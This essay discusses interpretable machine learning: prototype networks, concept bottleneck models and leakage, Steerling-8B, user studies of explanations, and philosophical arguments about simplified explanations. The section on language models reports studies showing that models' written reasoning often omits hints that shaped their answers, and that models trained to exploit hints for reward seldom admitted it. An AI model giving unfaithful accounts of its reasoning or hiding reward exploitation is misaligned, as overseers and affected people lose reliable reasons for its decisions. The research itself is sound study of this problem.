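A scorecard can be short because each column of a loan table, such as debt or length of residence, already means something. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 numbers, and none of them means much alone. Rudin says that limiting the number of inputs makes no sense for pixels. She suggests starting from how experts explain a visual judgement to one another, by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why they matter.

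### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, built this kind of explanation into a neural network called ProtoPNet and trained it to identify 200 species of bird. Its early layers come from an ordinary image classifier. They turn a photograph into a grid of seven by seven cells and describe each cell with a list of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is another list of the same length, which stands for a typical part of one species, such as a sparrow's head. The network compares each prototype with all 49 cells and scores the closest match as

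log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant. Each species has ten prototypes, and its total is a weighted sum of the similarity scores. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954 and the head prototype for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

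Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together to bring each photograph close to a prototype of its own species and keep it far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. The third adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network rarely identifies a bird by what it does not resemble. The network adds up the similarity scores to reach its answer, whereas a saliency map is calculated separately, after the network is finished.

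Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and compared each with the ordinary version on cropped photographs:

| Base network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |

Prototypes made the two weakest networks more accurate and lowered the accuracy of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to the best published models. But a reader then has to inspect up to 30 prototypes per species, and combining the ordinary networks would probably have made them more accurate too. On uncropped photographs, the combined prototype network reached 80.8 percent, and the best model it was compared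 with reached 86.5 percent.

The more serious difficulty is that "looks like" may not mean the same thing for the network as it does for people. The network measures distance between lists of numbers, and its training photographs were labelled only with species names, so training did not reward it for matching the resemblances that people see. Someone who sees two bird heads side by side may assume that the network matched them by shape when it matched them by colour. If it matched them by colour, a blue feeder in the background might score as highly as a blue head.

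The highlighted patch is also less exact than it appears. The software draws it by enlarging the seven-by-seven map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and boxing the top 5 percent. Each score is computed through many layers, so it can depend on pixels outside the box.

Chen and colleagues examined some of their prototypes and found that the training and test patches closest to each one generally showed the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Prototypes that matched several species usually showed background, and the software can remove them. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the similarity themselves, and we can't tell from a shared body part which property of it the network measured.

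Later work has tried to close the gap. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), also co-written by Rudin, illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one, so that people can more easily see what the patches share, such as a shade of blue. It reports accuracy comparable to that of earlier prototype networks. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate method to explain the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned, even though ProtoPNet was meant to make separate explanations unnecessary.

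### Concept bottleneck models

Another design uses named concepts instead of resemblance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the image, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A model that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might estimate whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space has narrowed, then calculate the grade from these estimates. If the second step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept contributes to the grade, and can correct a wrong concept and see the new grade.

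The network can only learn the concepts if people have labelled them in the training images, and the list of concepts may be incomplete. If two grades differ only in a feature that nobody listed, the second part can't tell them apart, while an ordinary network might. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such models often lose accuracy for this reason. Some designers add an unlabelled channel to carry what the concepts miss, which can recover accuracy but makes the answer depend partly on features nobody has named.

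Even the named concepts may carry information that their labels don't describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team inside the concept "young". Researchers call this leakage. It is possible because the first part usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose one hospital treats mostly severe cases. The network could give "bone spurs" 0.89 for X-rays from that hospital and 0.81 for similar X-rays from elsewhere. A doctor would read both as "probably present", but the second part could learn to give a higher grade to anything above 0.85.

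*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that leakage prevents us from reading a concept's value as the probability that the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that leakage makes correcting these values less effective. In the X-ray example, a doctor who changed 0.89 to 1 would edit the hospital signal along with the spurs.

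How much information leaks depends partly on training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three schemes:

| Scheme | How the second part learns |
|---|---|
| Independent | From people's concept labels |
| Sequential | From the predictions of a finished first part |
| Joint | Together with the first part, from its predictions |

Under joint training, the first part can learn to encode extra information in its concept predictions, and the second part can learn to use it. Under independent training, the second part is trained without those predictions, so it can't learn a code hidden in them. Rounding every concept to yes or no also reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* notes that a weaker form survives. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a pattern of wrong values can still encode information.

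Testing the model's accuracy will not expose leakage, because leakage tends to help accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a score that starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the rest one by one:

LEAK = (1/(kZ)) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0).

Here k is the number of concepts, Z is a scaling factor, and gap_ℓ is how much better the first ℓ learned concepts predict the answer than the true values of those concepts do. If the model's version of an irrelevant concept predicts the answer well, that version must contain other information. The test needs true concept labels, which are expensive, and a hospital buying a finished model might not have them.

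### When a language model explains itself

A language model can also write an explanation of its own output. It generates text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text so far. If a loan officer asks why it recommended a refusal, it generates a likely continuation of the conversation. Nothing in that process requires it to use the calculation that produced the refusal, so the reply is a post-hoc explanation, even though the same network wrote both.

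Models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering are a better case, since the answer can depend on what they have written. But the model can still use parts of the prompt that the reasoning omits. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts how Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by adding cues to test questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

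In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, the researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often the models' reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

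Young's own tests covered twelve models with public weights, or parameters, numbering between 7 billion and 685 billion. He gave each model 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. His 41,832 runs match one plain run and six hinted runs per question for each model. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 percent of the hinted runs. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by hints that appealed to the user's opinion, at 53.9 percent.

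The best of these rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the rates depend on how one decides whether a passage acknowledges a hint. In related work, Young found that three ways of deciding gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. The gap could also arise because final answers are short and because a keyword can appear in the notes without the hint being given as a reason. Whatever the cause, a bank that forwarded only the final answer would usually omit the factor that changed it.

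These tests also check for one planted influence at a time. A model that mentions the hint may leave out other influences, and nobody can plant every influence that might affect a real loan decision. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model for dangerous behaviour even if it isn't fully faithful. That is a reasonable use, but someone refused a loan needs to know the actual reasons.

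### Language models with built-in concepts

Some developers have tried to apply the concept bottleneck to language models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of named concepts into an existing model, and reports that the altered model performs as well as the original and gives mostly the same outputs. However, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that models with built-in interpretability typically do worse than opaque ones on large and complex tasks.

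The largest attempt described here is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, which has 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that marks which ones appear in each passage of the training text. Just before the model chooses its next word, a concept module splits its internal state into three parts:

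state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The final step is linear, so each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. A user can list the concepts that raised a word's score and turn any of them up or down. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with other openly available models of about the same size, using mostly those models' published scores. These are the averages before and after training to follow instructions:

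| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-following version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **33.6** |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 6 points below the average of its six rivals, and the instruction-following version about 12 points below the average of its five. Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because the developers of the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. The table doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the smaller amount of computing power, so the researchers trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept module. The module shifted the fitted relationship between computing power and performance by a small amount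 that did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that the module reduces performance only modestly, though it comes from the developer and from models well below 8 billion parameters. All the rivals in the table are far weaker than the best language models now available.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89 percent of the output of Steerling's instruction-following model, but that figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much a person can read. If named concepts contributed 20 percent, unnamed ones 69 percent and the remainder 11 percent, the score would still be 89 percent. After instruction training, the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, making them harder to separate. Leakage is possible here too, and the researchers give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

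Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The readable sum is the last step, and the billions of parameters that determine which concepts are active remain opaque. Steerling's sum can show that a "debt" concept raised the score of the word "refuse", but not why the network activated that concept for that applicant's letter.

### A network to read and a scorecard to decide

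Rudin's proposed ban would not apply where no interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one, but her weaker proposal would still oblige a developer to report how well a prototype network or concept model could perform. A developer could also use an opaque network to extract facts from images or text and an interpretable model to make the decision from those facts.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) does something close to this for images. An existing model that handles pictures and text writes several captions describing an image's attributes, and a separate classifier chooses the label from the captions. The captioning model stays fixed while the classifier is trained, so the captions cannot adapt to carry hidden signals about the label. People can read the captions, although a text classifier may itself be opaque.

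A bank could have a language model fill in a form from an applicant's letters and statements, with entries such as "lost a job in the past year", and then apply a published scorecard to the form. The applicant would see the entries and the points, and could dispute a wrong entry by pointing to the letter, without knowing how the model had read it. The scorecard would accurately show how the entries led to the decision, even if the model's explanation of how it read the documents was inaccurate.

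Mistakes in the entries would still matter, as typing errors do in the COMPAS questionnaire. The model may also make more mistakes for some groups, for instance if it rates the same work history as less stable when the applicant has a foreign name. The bank would have to check a sample of forms against the documents and compare error rates between groups.

Young describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues for questions that have a formal answer. The language model translates the question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. Anyone who reads code can follow the steps, but the method does not work for open-ended questions that can't be written as a program.

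Using an opaque model to extract facts and a scorecard to make the decision helps most when the facts are easier to check than the decision. For example, it is easier to check whether a borrower's letter mentions a lost job than whether the borrower will default. When a radiologist asks whether a scan shows a fracture, the fact to extract is the decision itself, so the scorecard would have only one row and would not explain the decision.

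## Do people understand and correct interpretable models better?

The argument for interpretable models depends on the assumption that people can do more with a readable model than with an opaque one, such as anticipate its output or notice its errors. But even when a bank publishes its scorecard, loan officers can misread it or never look at it. Researchers have tested the assumption by showing people different models, or the same model in different forms, and measuring what they do.

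### What each reader needs to follow

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Lipton also discusses whether people understand the training algorithm, for example whether it always arrives at the same solution. The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest is both simulatable and decomposable. The additive model for pneumonia is decomposable, because a doctor can study the asthma term alone, but hardly anyone could calculate with all 46 inputs in mind. A short scorecard built on principal components is easy to add up but not decomposable.

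Lipton suggests that simulatability may apply either to the whole model or to the calculation of a single output. The decision tree with 512 leaves is simulatable only in the second sense. That is enough for a clerk who handles one application, but an auditor needs either a model small enough to understand as a whole or parts that she can check one at a time.

The applicant needs to understand her own result and be able to dispute it. Lipton argues that an explanation helps with this only if its claims could turn out to be false and she has some way to change the decision when they are. "You have three late payments" meets the first condition, because she could disprove it with receipts. She may not need to understand much more than that. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged several kinds of explanation against the requirements of EU data protection law. Some found charts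 of SHAP values uninformative or possibly misleading, but one comment was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further.

The readable parts of a model can also mislead. Lipton says that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw a positive weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

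### Estimating apartment prices with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Within each group, some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the rest saw only the output. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

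In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. People who saw the two coefficients were clearly the best at guessing the model's prediction. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the opaque eight-input model. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

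The researchers then showed all participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's prediction, which makes it far too high. Participants who had a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than those who had none. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected it least, and later experiments tested why.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the set-up | Were people who saw the coefficients worse at correcting the model? |
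|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing any model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message pointing out the odd layout | No significant difference |

Part of the explanation may be that people stick to a number they have just written down. Those who saw the coefficients could predict the model's inflated price, and that prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those with an opaque model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower price, which helped their own estimates. But in experiment 4, which removed the prediction step, seeing the coefficients still made estimates worse unless people were warned to look at the layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues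 infer that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Consistent with this, people who saw the coefficients of the eight-input model did worst in the first two experiments at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices.

These participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy. An experienced loan officer might notice an odd application without a warning. The researchers tested only one kind of model on one task, and they note that rule lists or medical decisions might give different results. Still, their suggested remedies would cost a bank little. Its software could flag unusual applicants, and its officers could record their own judgement before they see the score.

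### Interpretable models against opaque models with explanations

Rudin's opponents usually propose keeping the opaque model and adding an explanation, so a fair test has to include that option. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) did so in two studies of 168 people each. School staff worked with models that predict whether a student will fail the final year, and people in the property business worked with models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one opaque model, shown with or without SHAP charts. Everyone also read an overview of how important each input was to the model overall.

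Bell and colleagues asked participants to predict each model's output for one student or house and then name the model's most important input. They found no significant difference between interpretable and opaque models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. School staff were best at predicting the output of the opaque model without a SHAP chart, and property workers were best with the opaque model that had one.

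When asked for the most important input, participants did worst with the decision tree. Many chose the input at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, although the overview showed otherwise. The input at the top of a tree is not always the most important, because an input that appears lower down in several branches can affect more predictions. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, as they do with a television.

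This is weaker evidence of equality than it may appear. Each person answered only one question per task for each model, and someone who guessed whether a student would fail would be right about half the time. If three quarters of the answers were correct, the difference between two groups of 160 answers would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so the studies could easily have missed a gap of five points. Participants could also have predicted any model's output from common sense, since a student who has failed courses before is likely to fail again. The second question was also confusing because it showed one student or house but asked about the whole model, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered about that one case.

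People may also take shortcuts when the full model is on the screen. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people used rules, weights or both to predict a model's output, and how that output would change if the inputs did, over 27,600 trials about wine quality and edible mushrooms. A simulated reader with limited memory and noisy judgement matched their answers better than simple stand-ins such as a decision tree or a linear regression. If people had carried out the displayed calculations exactly, simulating these limits should have done little to improve the match. Whether a model is simulatable therefore depends on the reader's memory and patience as well as on the length of the formula.

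In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a predictor that a computer rebuilt from SHAP explanations came within 0.005 of the interpretable additive model's AUC, but human readers might extract far less from the same explanations.

### When explanations increase trust in wrong answers

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a model's advice without making them better at judging it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone.

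Explanations can raise people's average accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and explanations make people accept its answers ten percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. People then get eight more questions right and two more wrong, a net gain of six. If the two extra mistakes are refusals of loans that the applicants would have repaid, the explanations have left those applicants worse off.

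Explanations seem most likely to help when people have little else to base a decision on. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. People were not very good at the task without explanations, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. A loan officer who already knows what a missed payment means may gain less from explanations.

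Researchers have to measure both judgement and trust to tell whether explanations improve judgement or only increase trust. In the design of *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts review cases with different versions of Shapley explanations and with none, and the researchers record accuracy, confidence and time separately. If confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, that would be a sign of over-trust.

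### Finding faults in the model

An interpretable model may help people more with checking the model as a whole than with checking a single case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the $350,000 coefficient that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that misled their participants. They say this weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model. Their participants saw the same coefficient while estimating a price but did not notice the problem. The doctors who read the pneumonia model were also examining the model, not treating a patient. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) adds that people are better at debugging a model when they have an accurate idea of how it behaves, citing a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues.

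But people who look for faults in a readable model often miss them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model and five had boosted trees with SHAP charts. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

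Only four of the eleven participants questioned the jump at 38. Three noticed that two inputs held the same information about education, and one noticed that the data listed a single type of employer under three names. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant, who had the additive model, said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

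Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 practitioners, using the same data and the same two tools. The models were about equally accurate (0.907 for the additive model and 0.904 for the boosted trees), so this was close to a direct comparison between an interpretable model and an opaque one with a post-hoc explanation. People with the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly, were more confident that they understood them, and found the work less demanding. Some participants in each group saw doctored charts that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. Among these participants, users of the additive model were appropriately less confident in the model than SHAP users were.

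This result supports Rudin, but some of the advantage may come from the design of the charts, which differed between the tools. Five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, where the additive method was developed. Users of the additive model were no more likely than SHAP users to mention suspicions about the data or the model, or to say that the model wasn't ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready.

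Only 5.6 percent of participants could accurately say what the score on a single-prediction chart represented, and 1.9 percent could do so for the other two kinds of chart. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years' experience saw doctored charts and reported nothing suspicious, while another with two months' experience was worried by the jump in the late thirties.

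Kaur and colleagues tested people who build models, and Bell and colleagues tested people who might use them. Neither study tested rejected applicants checking their own files or auditors with weeks to examine one scorecard. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues found in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) that most explanation methods have no clear use or intended user.

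## Does a decision need a fully faithful explanation at all?

People often overlook faults even in models they can read, so it is fair to ask how exact an explanation has to be. Some philosophers accept Rudin's claim that any explanation of an opaque model is partly wrong, but deny that this is a reason to give up such models. Other researchers distrust the explanations as much as she does but would keep thoroughly tested models. Another argument is that loan officers and judges don't give faithful explanations either.

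### Simplified models in science

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The law assumes the particles don't interact, which is false of every real gas. Physicists can add correction terms, but for nitrogen at room temperature and normal pressure the correction is only about one part in 5,000. At high pressure the interactions matter, so physicists use other equations.

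Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, draws on Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation keeps the factors that made a difference to the result and distorts only those that did not. On this theory, the gas law's false assumption is useful because it shows that the interactions are irrelevant, which a more accurate equation would obscure.

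Her example of a bad idealisation is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute no longer uses the shortcut in its model. Like the gas law, the Dutch model was simpler than reality, but its simplification changed the answer to the question people were asking.

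Sullivan reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that attribution methods such as LIME idealise in the good sense. In his view, LIME's short linear formula is simpler than the model, shows which inputs made a difference, and focuses on the pattern behind one decision. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that the methods are meant to do this, not that they succeed.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends surrogates more broadly. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque model's decisions. He proposes aiming instead for understanding, which can rest on something partly false. A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong, but passengers understand the network better with it than with an accurate plan. The map still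 has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

Páez discusses an example by another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, so he doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez compares him with an engineer who explains the collapse of a bridge using Newtonian physics. That theory is also false, strictly speaking, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Páez concludes that the demand for literal truth makes sense only in simple cases. The two examples can be read less sweepingly, since the errors in Newtonian physics are far too small to affect a bridge, whereas the homeowner is wrong about the cause itself. An explanation of a refused loan could likewise be slightly inaccurate or give the wrong cause.

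Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates with scientific models, but are less optimistic. An engineer knows that Newtonian physics is accurate enough for a bridge and that GPS satellites need corrections from general relativity. Someone given a surrogate as an explanation usually doesn't know which cases it covers or where it breaks down. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore consider surrogates useful for experts but potentially misleading for lay people, and they want researchers to develop explanations that people can question and use to contest a decision.

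Páez calls his view "exactly the opposite", because he thinks the resemblance to scientific models counts in favour of surrogates. The two positions are close in practice, though, because he requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible and completely open about its limits. A letter that gives two reasons and nothing else doesn't meet the second condition. He also sets a high standard for understanding. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand the warming, because they can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. By the same standard, an applicant who learns only that debt counted against her does not understand her refusal.

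The comparison with science also has a weakness that bears on Rudin's argument. Physicists idealise gases because they have to explain the gases that exist, whereas a bank chooses its model. If a scorecard predicts defaults equally well, the bank can use the scorecard instead and explain it exactly. The case for idealised explanations is therefore strongest where no interpretable model is accurate enough.

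### Two surrogates for one refused loan

To tell good idealisations from deceptive ones, Sullivan asks what the explanation is for, what kind of simplification it makes, whether it passes a test suited to that kind, and what the recipient is told about it. She derives two tests from Strevens's theory. In the first, which she calls *map*, the surrogate e must give the same output as the model b for every input:

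b(x) = e(x) for all x.

The second test, *elimination*, examines one decision at a time. If X is everything in the file and I is the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then removing any of them must leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y contained in I.

Someone can relax either test by requiring it to hold only with a certain probability.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 45 risk points for a missed payment, up to 20 for debt, depending on the amount, and 2 for having several credit cards. It refuses anyone with 50 points or more. Our applicant scores 45 + 20 + 2 = 67. Her file also records a late fee, which the model never uses. As before, everyone who missed a payment paid a late fee, and nobody else did.

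One surrogate leaves out a minor input by adding only the points for the missed payment and the debt. Another also leaves out that input, and gives the 45 points to the late fee instead of the missed payment. The two surrogates agree about every real applicant, so comparing their outputs on real files can't tell them apart. Strictly speaking, both fail *map*, because they approve a person the bank's model rejects. Someone with a missed payment, 4 points for debt and several cards has 51 points in the bank's model and 49 in theirs. If such people are rare, both surrogates pass the relaxed version.

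*Elimination* does separate them. The next table shows what happens to our applicant when the bank replaces every entry the explanation leaves out with one worth no points. It also includes an explanation that names both the missed payment and the late fee.

| Reasons named | Points left | Decision | Passes *elimination*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt | 65 | Refuse | Yes |
| Late fee, debt | 20 | Approve | No |
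| Missed payment, late fee, debt | 65 | Refuse | Yes |

Her refusal did not depend on the credit cards, so leaving them out is like ignoring the interactions in a gas. Citing the late fee instead of the missed payment is the homeowner's mistake. The last explanation passes even though it includes the late fee, which played no part, because the formula checks only the inputs that an explanation leaves out. To catch this error, the bank has to apply the other half of Strevens's idea and look for the smallest set of factors that still produces the result. That set excludes the late fee, because dropping it changes nothing.

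The first surrogate adequately explains the refusal but fails as advice. Suppose the applicant pays off enough debt to reduce those points from 20 to 4. The surrogate gives her 45 + 4 = 49 and predicts approval. The bank's model gives her 51 and refuses her again, because it counts the two points that the surrogate ignored. This is why Sullivan insists on settling the purpose first. An explanation of a decision only has to match the model, while advice also has to match the world in which she acts on it. For example, a better-paid job might raise her income but require a move that resets her length of residence.

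Advice can also hide the main reason for a decision. If the largest factor is something the applicant can't change, a list of helpful changes will omit it. Sullivan accepts this as long as the refusal letter presents the list as advice, not as an account of the decision. She doesn't quote any letter that does this. Several studies she cites also tested whether advice helped people understand the model, when they should have tested whether people could act on it.

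Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all risk distorting factors that made a difference. In one 2019 comparison, the best explanation method agreed with the opaque model only about 85 percent of the time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied *elimination*, but some existing methods come close. A sufficient reason passes this test automatically, because its guarantee covers every value the other inputs could take. For an ordinary attribution, the bank has to choose replacements for the removed inputs, and the result can depend on that choice, just as a Shapley value does.

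Sullivan also suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists do with two theories of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. Each method might reveal something the others miss, and a developer trying to hide discrimination would find it harder to fool them all. But there is no agreed rule for combining conflicting explanations, and several explanations can overwhelm people. She thinks this approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

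### Explanations that people can use

Recent research has shifted from whether explanations are accurate to what they help people do. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma, using the example of software that detects fake reviews. Explanations that stick closely to the model's internal workings can seem arbitrary or opaque to users. Users find explanations that resemble human reasoning useful and persuasive, but these may have little connection with what the model did. An explanation designed only to be faithful or only to make sense to users tends to do badly on the other aim.

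*Explanations are a Means to an End* measures an explanation's usefulness by estimating how much it could improve a person's decisions. It reanalysed the experiment on deceptive texts and another in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. For most types of explanation in the second experiment, the estimate was close to zero, because people could already work out most of what the explanations contained. Researchers could therefore have used the method to predict that these explanations would not help, by first testing a few people without them.

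This standard suits a loan officer, whose decisions can be checked against later repayments. By that standard, a simplified explanation is good enough if it helps the officer make better decisions. The applicant, however, wants to find a mistake or improve her next application. An explanation that cited the late fee would make sense to her, but she might spend weeks persuading her old lender to cancel the fee and still get 67 points from the bank's model.

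### Is testing enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and patients had good reason to take it because it worked. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged the same way. He thinks that when doctors' knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a system is accurate matters more than explaining how it works. Sullivan lists him among several writers who consider explanation methods unnecessary and would judge models by their reliability. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is a poorly defined goal and that people can often get what they want from it by other means, such as checking the data or comparing outcomes between groups.

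Some members of this camp distrust post-hoc explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who work on AI in medicine, called the current methods a "false hope" in 2021. They agreed with Rudin that a doctor can't rely on these explanations for an individual patient. Rudin would replace the opaque model with a readable one, but they would stop asking for explanations and test the opaque model rigorously, including on patients from other hospitals.

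Whether testing can replace explanation depends on which faults the tests can find. The additive model for pneumonia would have passed a test on old records, although it treated asthma as protective. Defenders of testing can reply that old records are a poor test and that drug regulators demand more. A proper trial would compare deaths at hospitals that followed the model's advice with deaths at hospitals that did not. It could expose the error, but only after hospitals had sent patients with asthma home. The doctors who read the model found the error without harming anyone. Because reading and testing find different faults, a hospital that can do both has no reason to choose between them.

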